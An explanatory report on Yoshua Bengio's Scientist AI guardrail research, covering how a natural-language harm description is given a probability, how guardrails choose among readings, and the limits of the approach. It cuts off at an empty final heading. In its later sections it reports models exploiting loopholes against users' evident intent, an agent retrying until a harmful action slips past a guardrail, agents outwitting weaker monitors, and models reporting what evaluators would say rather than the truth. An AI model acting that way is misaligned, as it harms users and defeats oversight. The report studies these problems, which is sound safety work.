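# Stating Harm in Natural Language and Estimating Its Probability

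## How a sentence about harm can be given a probability

A safety specification is a statement, in words or in mathematics, of which outcomes an AI must not cause. Mathematical specifications suit machines that have a few measurable quantities to keep within limits, such as the distance between two aircraft. Nobody has a formula of that kind for harm to people in general. Since 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has worked with several groups of co-authors on another route. People describe the harm in ordinary language, and an AI estimates the probability that a proposed action would make the description come true. A guardrail, which is a check on the actions or answers of an AI system, then blocks the action if that probability is too high. In 2025 Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, put the guardrail's question in plain words: is this action likely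 to cause harm? If so, reject it. (LawZero is the non-profit institute that Bengio founded in Montreal that year.)

Suppose a user who has slept badly for a week tells a mental-health chatbot that colleagues are plotting against them, and the chatbot drafts a reply that agrees. The operators have set the guardrail to prevent one outcome: "The chatbot causes severe mental-health harm to users who were healthy before." The guardrail needs a probability for that sentence before the reply is sent. Nobody knows for certain how such replies affect people, and "severe mental-health harm" has no exact definition. Bengio's approach treats both as uncertainty about which explanation of the evidence is right.

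### Weighing theories

A theory, in this context, is one candidate explanation of the data, which also predicts how likely harm is. (Bengio's early writing calls it a hypothesis.) Its prior is its probability before anyone looks at the evidence. Its likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the theory were true. Its posterior is its probability once the evidence has come in, and Bayes' rule makes this proportional to the product of the other two:

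$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau) \times P(D \mid \tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the theory and $D$ the data.

Suppose there are only two theories about the chatbot. Under the first, its agreement soothes people and their suspicion passes. Under the second, its agreement feeds a delusion. The first theory has a prior of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and the records of past conversations have a probability of 0.10 under the first and 0.05 under the second. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding probability gives 0.08 and 0.01, and dividing each product by their sum gives posteriors of about 0.89 and 0.11. The second theory is now less probable, but it is not refuted.

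In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a February 2024 post on his website, Bengio proposed that an AI should not take an action if any plausible theory predicts that the action would cause major harm. His theories are computer programs of any length, and their prior halves with every extra bit of description, so simpler theories start with higher probability. The correct theory is one of the plausible ones, so if a search finds no plausible theory that predicts harm, the AI can treat the action as safe. This argument assumes that the candidates include the correct theory, or at least the best one a human could conceive, and that the data are not consistently wrong.

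In symbols, with $a$ for the action, $c$ for the context and $H$ for the harm event (a variable that is true if the specified harm occurs), the AI looks for a theory with

$$P(\tau, H \mid a, c, D) > \text{threshold}$$

The left side is the theory's posterior multiplied by the probability of harm that it predicts. If the second chatbot theory predicts harm with probability 0.5, the product is about 0.06, and a threshold of 0.01 blocks the reply. A system that kept only the most probable theory, which might predict harm with probability 0.001, would have sent it. Bengio objects that neural networks trained in the usual ways tend to settle on one explanation and drop the rest, because the training objective doesn't require them to keep the others. More data of the same kind may not help, since even infinitely many passive observations can fit several causal models that predict different effects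 of an intervention.

The formula is somewhat more lenient than the rule in words. A theory with a posterior of 0.005 that predicts certain death falls below a threshold of 0.01. What counts as "plausible" depends on that threshold, which someone has to choose.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, and nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, but the most worried member's estimate of the probability of harm is never lower than the right member's. The paper develops this into bounds on that probability.

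### Where the meaning of "harm" comes from

So far, this report has assumed that each theory assigns a probability to harm. This assumption is easy to accept when harm means a death, but much harder for "severe mental-health harm". The 2024 post addresses this difficulty in a single paragraph.

Bengio would have the AI consider every plausible interpretation of harm, given all of human culture in its data. People might first clarify in natural language which kind of harm they care about, through a democratic process or with a text such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He rejects the more obvious method of training the AI on thousands of situations that people have labeled harmful or harmless, because he thinks it would too easily overfit, learning the quirks of the examples instead of the concept. For example, if most of the harmful transcripts in a training set mentioned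 drugs or weapons, the AI might well judge a calm reply that endorses a delusion to be harmless.

This division of labour has some merit. Article 5 of the Declaration forbids "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment" and defines none of the three adjectives, yet judges, historians and novelists have used those words for centuries in ways that narrow down what they can mean. An AI that had learned from all that writing would have far more evidence of their meaning than a list of labelled cases could provide. But the post doesn't explain how an interpretation of a word gets a probability. It only sketches how theories and language might connect. Training should favour theories that convert into natural language and back with as little error as possible, and human theories should convert into the AI's internal language in the same way. Bengio wants this mainly so that people can inspect the AI's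 explanations.

The Bayesian oracle paper, first posted in August 2024, shows exactly where the gap lies. In its simplest setting an AI considers action $a$ in state $s$, and the chance of harm under a theory is a sum over the states $s'$ that might follow (leaving out a reward term):

$$P(H=1 \mid s, a, \tau) = \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s, a)\, P_{\text{harm}}(H=1 \mid s')$$

The first factor is a forecast of what will happen. The second is the probability that what happens counts as harm, and all the difficulty of stating harm in language lies in this factor. Bengio and colleagues say a language model could supply it, "perhaps unreliably". For their theorems, they assume that someone has already specified harm, possibly in words, and that the posterior reflects any ambiguity.

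The fifth of the six open problems they list at the end is how to turn a natural-language safety specification into a random variable, that is, a quantity of uncertain value whose probability can be computed under different conditions. Their example of such a specification is Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 that trains a model against a written list of principles. They write that labelling enough examples by hand is impractical, and for a solution they point to Bengio's post. They credit it with proposing to learn to interpret sentences as formal random variables, so that a distribution over formal interpretations captures the ambiguity of the words. This credit is generous, because the post covers the many interpretations and the translation between theories and language but never spells out how a sentence becomes a random variable.

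### Sentences as variables

Two years later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave a much fuller answer in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It is part of a design Bengio calls Scientist AI, which estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. The design has three stages. The first converts raw text into records of a standard form. The second trains a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate probabilities from those records. The third is ordinary code around the Predictor that selects which answers to release and applies the guardrail. Training rewards the Predictor only for how well its answers match the posterior, never for their effects in the world, so it should have no incentive to bias its estimates of harm towards any outcome.

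The basic unit is the valid statement, which describes a determinate property of the world and so is either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is valid, although nobody yet knows whether it is true. "Hello!" is not valid, and neither is "Red is the best color", which expresses a taste. Adding context can often make an invalid statement valid. For example, "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" is valid because it makes a true-or-false claim about a person.

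Every valid statement names a statement-variable, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Statements can be combined with "not" and "and", and the harm event $H$ is one such statement or combination. The Predictor takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, its estimate of the posterior probability that $y$ is true given $x$. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates this with the Montreal sentence and an output of 0.05. Getting that number doesn't require anyone to write a formula for rain in Montreal, and on this view the same is true of harm. The second factor in the sum above is no longer separate, because the sentence about harm is now a variable in the model of the world. The theories are now causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on others.

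The operators' sentence about the chatbot is not quite precise enough to be given a probability, because it leaves open which chatbot, how many users and by when. A usable version might read: "By 31 December 2030, conversations with chatbot C have caused severe mental-health harm to at least 100 users who were healthy when they began." Bengio and colleagues use a similar example, a severe mental-health harm that affects some number of initially healthy users. The word "severe" is still vague, and to handle this they rely on semantic coverage, the property of not confidently ruling out the intended reading unless the data logically require it.

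A sentence such as "Chatbot C treats its users unacceptably" would be harder to give a probability, because it has the grammar of a factual claim but may only express disapproval. Philosophers disagree about whether moral sentences can be true, and Bengio and colleagues take no side. They record that a given person said "torture is wrong", since everyone can agree that the person either said it or didn't, and they restrict their accuracy argument to claims with a determinate truth value. People therefore have to make the moral judgement earlier, when they decide which event to call $H$, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a normative decision for humans.

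### What people say and what is true

The Predictor must learn about chatbots and mental health from text, and most text consists of people's claims. A system that took them all as true would accept many false claims, and one that only learned to continue the text would predict what people say about harm rather than whether harm occurs.

Bengio and colleagues want to sort every record into one of two kinds, through a process they call contextualization. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that has actually run, or a proven statement. A communication act is a record that someone said something, with the source, venue and time, but without asserting that what they said is true. Anything doubtful counts as a communication act by default. The paper's example is the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward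 at 9.8 m/s². It is true that the society stated this, but the claim itself can still have a probability close to zero.

In the chatbot example, a server log of how many messages a user sent is a measurement. A psychiatrist's report that the chatbot triggered a patient's psychosis and the company's statement that it did not are both communication acts. These two statements contradict each other, but the records of them are both accurate because they record only what each party said.

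The system must next link the claims to the world. For each record of somebody claiming $x$, it must consider "$x$ is true" as a hidden variable, which nobody observes directly but which may help explain the record. A second model, the Explainer, proposes this variable along with other candidate explanations, and the Predictor assigns the probabilities. Training adjusts these probabilities to better account for the records.

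Suppose the probability that the chatbot triggered this patient's psychosis is 0.1 before anyone reports anything, and the psychiatrist would write the report with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.03 if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.027), or about 0.69. Suppose also that the company would be almost as likely to issue its denial if the claim were true (0.90) as if it were false (0.95). The denial then lowers the probability only to 0.68. The estimate for the sentence about 100 users combines many such cases with any available measurements.

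Bengio and colleagues argue that the hidden variable should represent whether a claim is true, not whether most people believe it. Facts usually cause claims, since people's beliefs tend to come from the state of the world. One fact can also explain reports by many authors in many languages, while a model without it would have to account for each report separately. A variable with some other meaning would be inconsistent with paraphrases, translations and measurements, and would take longer to describe. Bengio and colleagues label it an assumption that the variable will represent truth, and they suggest tests, such as checking whether a claim and its translation receive the same probability.

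Research on existing language models partly supports the idea. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examines why these models develop an internal direction that separates true statements from false ones. It proposes that they do so because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and falsehoods near falsehoods. A model that recognizes a text about a faked moon landing as false can predict the text better by raising the probability that it goes on to call the Earth flat. In the paper's simplified setting, however, "true" means whatever is frequent in the training data about a subject, so a widespread error counts as true. This matters for harm because most existing text does not yet reflect new kinds of harm. The Scientist AI design can use measurements and source records to counter popular opinion. For mental health, these measurements are limited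 because Bengio and colleagues class people's thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so we can only infer their probability.

Once the Predictor is trained, the guardrail uses it to estimate the probability of $H$ if the chatbot's reply is sent and if it is not, and blocks the reply when sending it raises the risk too much. $H$ must be the claim that the harm occurs, because "someone said that the harm would occur" is a different variable with a different probability. In a toy example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55% and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to an event the designers have marked as harmful, so the system declines to answer.

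### Requirements and software

No program yet converts ordinary text into valid statements of the right kind, and all the other steps depend on this conversion. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for it but state that they "do not provide a completed algorithm". They expect some misfiled records and would have the system abstain more often where it might have made such errors. They also do not want the Predictor to start out as an existing language model, though they think experiments with a converted one could provide evidence for the approach. Their planned future work includes testing whether the Predictor's probabilities attach to the intended meanings.

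LawZero does not appear to have published an implementation since. The papers listed on its *Research* page include overviews of the design and an experiment on whether language models can detect noise added to their own activations, but no working contextualizer or trained Predictor. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

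## When the description of harm has several readings

Even with a date and a number of users, the operators' sentence about chatbot C has several possible readings. Saying that users were "healthy" when they began might mean that they had no diagnosis or that they had no symptoms. A guardrail that uses the wrong reading can estimate its probability very accurately and still let through replies it should block.

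### What people can disagree about

Suppose two psychiatrists read a draft reply and disagree about whether sending it risks the harm in the specification. They may expect different things to happen to the user. Records of similar conversations would help settle that disagreement, and Bayes' rule handles this kind of uncertainty well.

They may instead have understood a word in two different senses, as with "healthy". This is ambiguity, and the operators could clear it up by saying which sense they meant. "Severe" is vague rather than ambiguous. One bad night is not severe harm and a month in hospital is, but there is no particular day in between when distress becomes severe. Asking the operators may not help, because they may never have chosen a boundary.

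The psychiatrists may also disagree about values. After months of talking to the chatbot, a user might cut off their family, join a strict religious community and report being happier. Two psychiatrists could agree on every fact and on the meaning of every word, and still disagree about whether the chatbot harmed this user.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "ambiguity" and "vagueness" loosely. It measures how ambiguous a rule is by asking several people whether the rule permits each of a set of cases. If $\bar{x}$ is the average answer for a case, from 0 for no to 1 for yes, the case scores $4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$, and the rule's score is the average over all cases. A case gets the maximum score of 1 if nobody can decide, or if people split evenly between a firm yes and a firm no. The score splits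 exactly into a part for indecision and a part for disagreement. Operators would want to see both parts, since indecision suggests that they should draw a clearer boundary, while firm disagreement may mean that people's values differ.

In Bengio's approach, whatever the wording leaves open becomes uncertainty in the posterior. This is natural for forecasts and for ambiguity, since the operators did mean one thing or the other. It is less natural for vagueness. If nobody ever fixed the boundary of "severe", a probability of 0.3 that it lies at two weeks of distress is not the probability of any fact (though some philosophers hold that vague words do have exact boundaries, which we cannot know). With values, the weights work like votes, because giving one moral view 0.7 and another 0.3 decides how much each of them counts.

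### Semantic coverage

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require only that the Predictor have semantic coverage, which means it must not confidently rule out the reading the operators intended. It does not have to work out which reading that is. If the operators meant "no symptoms", a Predictor that gives this reading a probability of 0.05 arguably has coverage, but one that treats "no diagnosis" as the only possible meaning does not. The definition is somewhat vague because it sets no threshold for "confidently".

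Bengio and colleagues argue that training will supply coverage. Existing language models already understand language well, and a Predictor close to its target should understand it about as well, because contextualization adds information to the original text and removes none. The need for consistency that should tie a hidden variable to the truth of a claim should also tie each sentence to its meaning. Finally, the meaning of a new sentence depends on the meanings of its parts, so a system that has learned "severe" and "users" elsewhere can interpret them in a new combination. Bengio and colleagues label their conclusion about coverage an assumption too, and suggest testing it with pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect.

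This argument works better against bizarre meanings than against ordinary ones. A variable that meant "harm occurred, except on Tuesdays" would conflict with a lot of text and take longer to describe. But "healthy" can mean "no diagnosis" or "no symptoms", and both meanings are short and used by medical writers. Varied data should therefore give both readings some probability, which is all that coverage requires. However, the weights would mostly reflect how people generally use the word, and these operators may have meant something less common.

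### Is "this action harms people" true or false?

The accuracy argument in the 2026 paper applies only to statements with a determinate truth value. "This action harms people" probably doesn't have one as it stands. It leaves open how much damage counts and whose values decide what damage is. It also leaves open the comparison. A reply might leave a user more anxious than they were yesterday but less anxious than silence would have left them. (The guardrail in the 2026 paper settles this last question by comparing release with withholding.)

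A person can remove the ambiguity by specifying one reading, for example "sending this reply will lead to this user's admission to hospital for psychosis within a year". An ambiguous sentence corresponds to several statement-variables, each true or false, plus the question of which one its writers meant. The Predictor can infer a probability for each answer to that question, but nobody can check the answer by direct observation because it concerns people's intentions.

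This treatment does not suit disagreements about values. If the humans who choose the harm event word it in a way that leaves a moral question open, the system will in effect decide that question for them by how it weights the readings.

### Three ways to decide

Suppose the operators are considering one reply to one user, and everyone agrees about what is likely to happen. Only the meaning of "severe mental-health harm" is in doubt. The guardrail should block the reply if the probability of harm is above 0.05. (All the numbers are invented.)

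| Reading | Weight (posterior) | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to hospital | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| A new psychiatric diagnosis | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| A month of distress | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

The simplest rule is to average the probability of harm over the readings, weighting each by how likely it is to be the intended one. The average here is about 0.036, so the guardrail allows the reply. This average is the ordinary posterior probability of harm, and it is hard to object to if the weights are right. But if the operators meant a month of distress, the guardrail has allowed a reply with a 60% chance of causing it.

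The guardrail in the 2026 paper also starts from this average, but its threshold applies to how much answering raises the log-odds of harm compared with withholding the answer. If the average were 0.01 with no reply, sending the reply would multiply the odds of harm by about 3.7, and a strict enough threshold would block the reply. A hazardous reading pushes the guardrail towards withholding "on its own", as Bengio and colleagues say, but only in proportion to the reading's weight.

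The Bayesian oracle paper offers two more cautious rules. For the first, Proposition 3.3, Bengio and colleagues select the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability:

$$\tilde{\tau} \in \arg\max_\tau \; P(\tau \mid D)\, P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D)$$

where $x$ is the context, including the proposed action. The guardrail then uses the harm probability of that theory alone. In the example each theory is the shared forecast combined with one reading. The largest product belongs to "a month of distress", whose harm probability of 0.6 is far above the limit, so the guardrail blocks the reply. (The rule in the February 2024 post compares the product itself with the threshold. Here that would be 0.03 against 0.05, and the reply would pass.)

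The proposition states that, after enough data, the selected theory predicts at least as much harm as the correct one. This is because the correct theory eventually has the highest posterior, so another theory can have a larger product of posterior and harm probability only by predicting more harm. However, the proof assumes that observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that every theory predicts a different distribution of observations. Readings that differ only in what they count as harm can predict the same observations. In that case the guarantee no longer applies, although the rule can still make the guardrail more cautious.

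Proposition 4.5 drops both requirements. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps the theory in place $n$ if

$$P(\tau_n \mid D) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_m \mid D)$$

A theory stays in the set if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail uses the highest harm probability in the set. With $\alpha = 0.1$, "a new psychiatric diagnosis" stays in, because 0.25 is more than a tenth of 0.95, but "a month of distress" does not, because 0.05 is less than a tenth of 1. The highest harm probability in the set is 0.02, so the guardrail allows the reply. With $\alpha = 0.04$, all three readings stay in, and the guardrail blocks the reply.

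So the decision depends on $\alpha$, and the proposition limits the choice. To guarantee with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the set's highest harm probability is never below the true one, the operators need

$$\alpha < \delta\, P(i^*)$$

where $P(i^*)$ is the prior of the correct theory. This follows from a fact about Bayesian updating: if a theory is correct, the chance that its posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. As long as it stays above that level it also stays above $\alpha$, and the combined probability on the right of the inequality is never more than 1, so the theory remains in the set.

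If "a month of distress" is correct and had a prior of 0.05, then 95% assurance requires $\alpha$ below 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. An $\alpha$ this low would also admit readings with a weight of about one in 400. If any passing worry counts as severe harm on one of these readings, the guardrail would block almost every reply. The operators also don't know which reading is correct, so they cannot know its prior and have to guess how low to set $\alpha$. A simpler bound in the same paper avoids the set and divides the largest product by $\delta P(i^*)$. In this example it gives 0.03 / 0.0025 = 12, which is useless as a bound because a probability cannot exceed 1.

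Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, lists overcaution first among the open questions. The oracle paper suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the AI. This might remove some far-fetched readings, but it would do less for conflicts of values, because a worst-case rule lets any single reading in the set block an action. If one reading counts advice to leave an unhappy marriage as harm, and another counts advice to stay as harm, the guardrail may block both.

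### A test without language

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated game called an exploding bandit. The agent has 10 actions, each with 10 known yes-or-no features, but it isn't told which features earn a reward. This gives 1,024 candidate theories. The agent learns from its rewards, which include random noise. If a reward exceeds a set level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends; otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 steps. The agent seeks high rewards, so its aim conflicts with safety by design.

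Over 10,000 episodes, the averaging rule prevented explosions when the limit on harm was strict, but often didn't when it was looser. The results for Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on $\alpha$. The guardrail rejected few actions when $\alpha$ was near 1, and the agent often died, but it rejected almost everything when $\alpha$ was near 0, so the agent rarely died and earned little. Values in between gave results closer to those of the averaging rule, sometimes worse and sometimes better. The rule from Proposition 3.3 was about as cautious as the guardrail with a very low $\alpha$, although the game violates that proposition's assumptions.

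With 1,024 equally likely theories, Proposition 4.5 guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. At higher values the rule still overestimated the risk much more often than the proposition requires, but mainly for the safer actions. When an action had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the danger.

Harm in this game is a reward above a certain number, and this definition is the same in all 1,024 theories. The experiment therefore tests caution about what will happen, but not about what words mean.

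### Why more data may not settle the meaning

Evidence changes the relative weight of two theories only when they predict it differently:

$$\frac{P(\tau_1 \mid D)}{P(\tau_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(\tau_1)}{P(\tau_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid \tau_1)}{P(D \mid \tau_2)}$$

If two theories always give the data the same probability, the last fraction is always 1, so no amount of data changes the ratio.

The oracle paper considers two theories about what the harm variable means. In the first, the variable is true when harm has occurred, and in the second, it is true when someone has recorded harm. While the recording works properly, both theories predict the same data, so if the first had a prior of 0.02 and the second 0.06, the second stays three times as probable. Suppose the recording then fails, and the log shows no harm when the chatbot has harmed a user. If that log entry had a probability of 0.01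 under the first theory and 0.9 under the second, it makes the second theory, which has the wrong meaning of harm, 270 times as probable as the first.

Bengio and colleagues find that Proposition 4.5 gives some protection. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the probability that the set keeps both theories for as long as the recording has not failed approaches 1. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the AI can try to avoid the first tampering while that theory still has enough weight to matter.

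The paper proves this only for harm that occurred and harm that someone recorded. The same algebra should extend to other pairs of readings, though this is an inference. Suppose every user in the records with symptoms also had a diagnosis, and every user with a diagnosis had symptoms. More records of the same kind could not show whether the operators meant "healthy" as having no symptoms or having no diagnosis. Other evidence could, such as any notes the operators left on earlier drafts, or their answer when asked about a user with symptoms but no diagnosis.

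### How far current models disagree

Language models already apply written rules to AI behaviour, and the outcome can depend on which reading they choose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played a lift controller bound by Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to protect them, but later let them out because it judged that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

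In a systematic test, He and colleagues rewrote 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models as simple rules. Five open models judged whether chatbot replies from 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For two of them, one about equal treatment and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85%. The models were judging existing replies and didn't have to forecast anything, so their disagreements came from how they read the rule and the reply, although some were presumably mistakes.

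The first remedy they tested was to tell all five models to use the same method of interpretation, chosen from 12 based on legal practice. One method is to read rules narrowly, and another is to read them broadly in light of their purpose. On 5,000 conversations and the five rules with the most disagreement, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models were given no method. Many methods reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

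The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model used all 12 methods in turn, standing in for 12 interpreters, and another revised five rules to reduce disagreement among the verdicts. To measure disagreement, He and colleagues used entropy, which is 0 when all interpreters agree. On the same 5,000 conversations, average entropy ranged from 0.265 to 0.413 for the original rules and from 0.016 to 0.096 for the best revisions.

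These are large improvements, but revising a rule to increase agreement can change its meaning. One original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, but the revision only forbids promoting or condoning them. A reply about growing tomatoes clearly satisfies the revision but arguably breaks the original. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change, though a lawyer might see one. Consistency does not guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

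Later studies also find considerable disagreement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case they disagreed about a detailed homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 found no scientific falsehood in it, which is a fair reading if omissions don't count as falsehoods. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clifford and colleagues in which different models applying the same constitution agreed 73% of the time.

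A single model can also reach different verdicts on the same scenario under the same rule. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models 57 rules simplified from the Model Spec and 500 scenarios. The models judged the scenarios against each rule alone and then against the full list. Depending on the model, the verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, nearly always becoming more lenient. One rule forbids a model from pursuing objectives it wasn't given, and all six judges were less likely to find violations of it when they saw it in the list. In one scenario, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violations of any rule when it saw the full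 list.

Training one of the models for consistency cut its rate of contradictory verdicts from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules also helped, and the two best rewritten lists both included explicit statements of which rules take priority.

This matters for operators who list many kinds of harm in one specification. By the laws of probability, "harm A or harm B occurs" is at least as likely as "harm A occurs", so a Predictor that matched the posterior would never lower its estimate when a harm was added to the list. Operators could check whether a trained Predictor breaks this rule by comparing its estimate for the whole list with its estimate for each harm.

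## Loopholes and estimation errors

Operators who list many kinds of harm can still leave one out. Suppose a user of chatbot C has already been diagnosed with mild depression, and over several months the chatbot talks them out of treatment until they need hospital care. The operators would have wanted to prevent this, but their specification covers only users who were healthy when they began, which this user was not on any plausible reading. The guardrail could correctly estimate a very low probability for the specified harm and let every reply pass.

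This is a loophole, an action that a specification was meant to forbid but that its wording, as interpreted, allows. Cautious rules for choosing among readings don't help here, because none of the readings covers this user.

### Models that exploit loopholes

A gap in the wording matters more if an AI system has a reason to look for it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tests models that are given such a reason. In the simplest test, a model has a stock of objects, such as pencils or gold rings, and is instructed to keep as many as possible while complying with the user's requests. When the user asks for "some" pencils, handing over one arguably satisfies the request's wording, but people who ask for "some" usually want more than one.

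Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. Misunderstanding the request does not explain this, because the model chose the right answer every time Choi and colleagues asked whether the user wanted one object or more than one. It gave away no more when it had 10,000 objects than when it had 10. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Qwen 2.5 models and several small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 tended to give away more than one.

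Another test used ambiguous grammar. In a card game, a player earned 10 points if the card was "diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a black heart with an H. It set out both ways of grouping the conditions, then claimed the 90 points. It exploited such ambiguities more often than any other model, though far from every time. A parallel test with tax rules is harder to interpret because, according to many of the models, the government would prefer people to pay less tax.

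These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers gave them a conflicting goal, so the rates may not carry over to current systems. The rates probably matter less than the finding that a model can identify what a person meant and still act on a different reading that suits its goal. This gives some support to Bengio's plan to separate interpretation from action, since Llama read the request correctly when asked only what the user wanted.

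### Optimization against a definition of harm

Bengio and colleagues concede that choosing the right harm event is very difficult. In the 2026 paper, they write that a definition able to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) on its own. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring action a definition permits will tend to find cases where the definition differs from what its writers intended. If the chatbot scores well by keeping users online, and the definition doesn't count harm to users who are already ill, the search may well select actions that keep those users online and harm them.

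Their reply is that $H$ does not need to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. Nobody rewards the Predictor for making $H$ more or less likely, so training gives it no reason to search for gaps in the wording. This seems right as far as the Predictor is concerned. (Training must include enough questions about $H$, so the choice of $H$ does influence what the Predictor practises on, but not which answers score well.)

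The reply is much weaker when a separate agent proposes the actions, a setup that Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow. Even if the Predictor has no goals, the agent does, and the guardrail can block actions that serve them. The agent doesn't need to understand the guardrail to get past it. If each harmful proposal had an independent 1% chance of passing, an agent that kept trying would have a 95% chance of getting one through within about 300 attempts. An agent that learned from its rejections would probably need fewer attempts.

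Bengio accepts much of this in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He says a separately trained agent might find a loophole in the guardrail, especially if it had data on what the guardrail had rejected before. He calls the completely adversarial case "hopeless". He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, as one neural network that answers two kinds of question. Developers could then keep the agent from exploiting areas where the guardrail's estimates are unreliable. The guardrail would also estimate its own uncertainty and reject actions when that uncertainty was too high.

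This should help when the estimate is wrong, but it would do little for the user with depression. That estimate is accurate and may be quite certain, because $H$ excludes this user. LawZero also can't use joint training for its first planned products, which will check other companies' AI systems. Bengio describes such a guardrail as a way to reduce the risks somewhat and gain time.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that an agent could outwit a much less intelligent guardrail. Bengio agreed, but replied that a guardrail needs less computing power because it specializes in predicting harm. This reply is only partly convincing, because the guardrail has to understand a plan to predict its harm, and an agent with more knowledge of biology or computer security could propose plans that the guardrail does not understand. Bengio himself says later in the interview that an agent could defeat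 a less intelligent monitor.

### Answers that people would judge true

Even with a perfect definition of harm, the guardrail can still misestimate its probability. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one way this could happen. Developers train a model to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from an engineer who happens to be right about every training example. The model might learn to predict whether code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both strategies score perfectly in training and differ only on later code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

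Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report what it believes instead of what people would judge true. A guardrail that reported human judgments instead would estimate how likely psychiatrists are to conclude that a reply caused harm, so its estimate would be too low for the kinds of manipulation they tend to miss.

Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about "robustly capable" models, whose answers remain optimal for their objective however conditions change. If a model can learn to predict mistakes the evaluator makes during training, every robustly capable model will simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make them under some other conditions, a robustly capable model may still simulate the evaluator.

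This impossibility result for perfect feedback assumes that the training method is indifferent between all models that are robustly capable in training. It shows that a dishonest model is possible, but not how likely one is. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the model share a set of variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. An unclear word such as "healthy" would therefore be a further problem.

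They state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both this paper and the 2026 Scientist AI paper.) The fit is not exact, because the theorems concern feedback from an evaluator, while the Predictor learns from a fixed set of records. But the hidden variable "the chatbot harmed this user" could similarly come to represent either harm or what well-informed people would call harm. Bengio and colleagues expect it to represent actual harm, so they in effect assume that their training method favors that interpretation.

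Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution. The Explainer has to state in ordinary language which hidden variables an answer relies on, and the probabilities of those statements feed into the answer, so training penalizes an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion. People can also query the Predictor directly about anything it can express in words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might still contain beliefs it cannot express in words. They argue that a hidden goal would be dangerous only if it appeared in the explanations or caused coordinated errors on many safety questions, and they expect training to produce such errors very rarely.

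### A test of consistency

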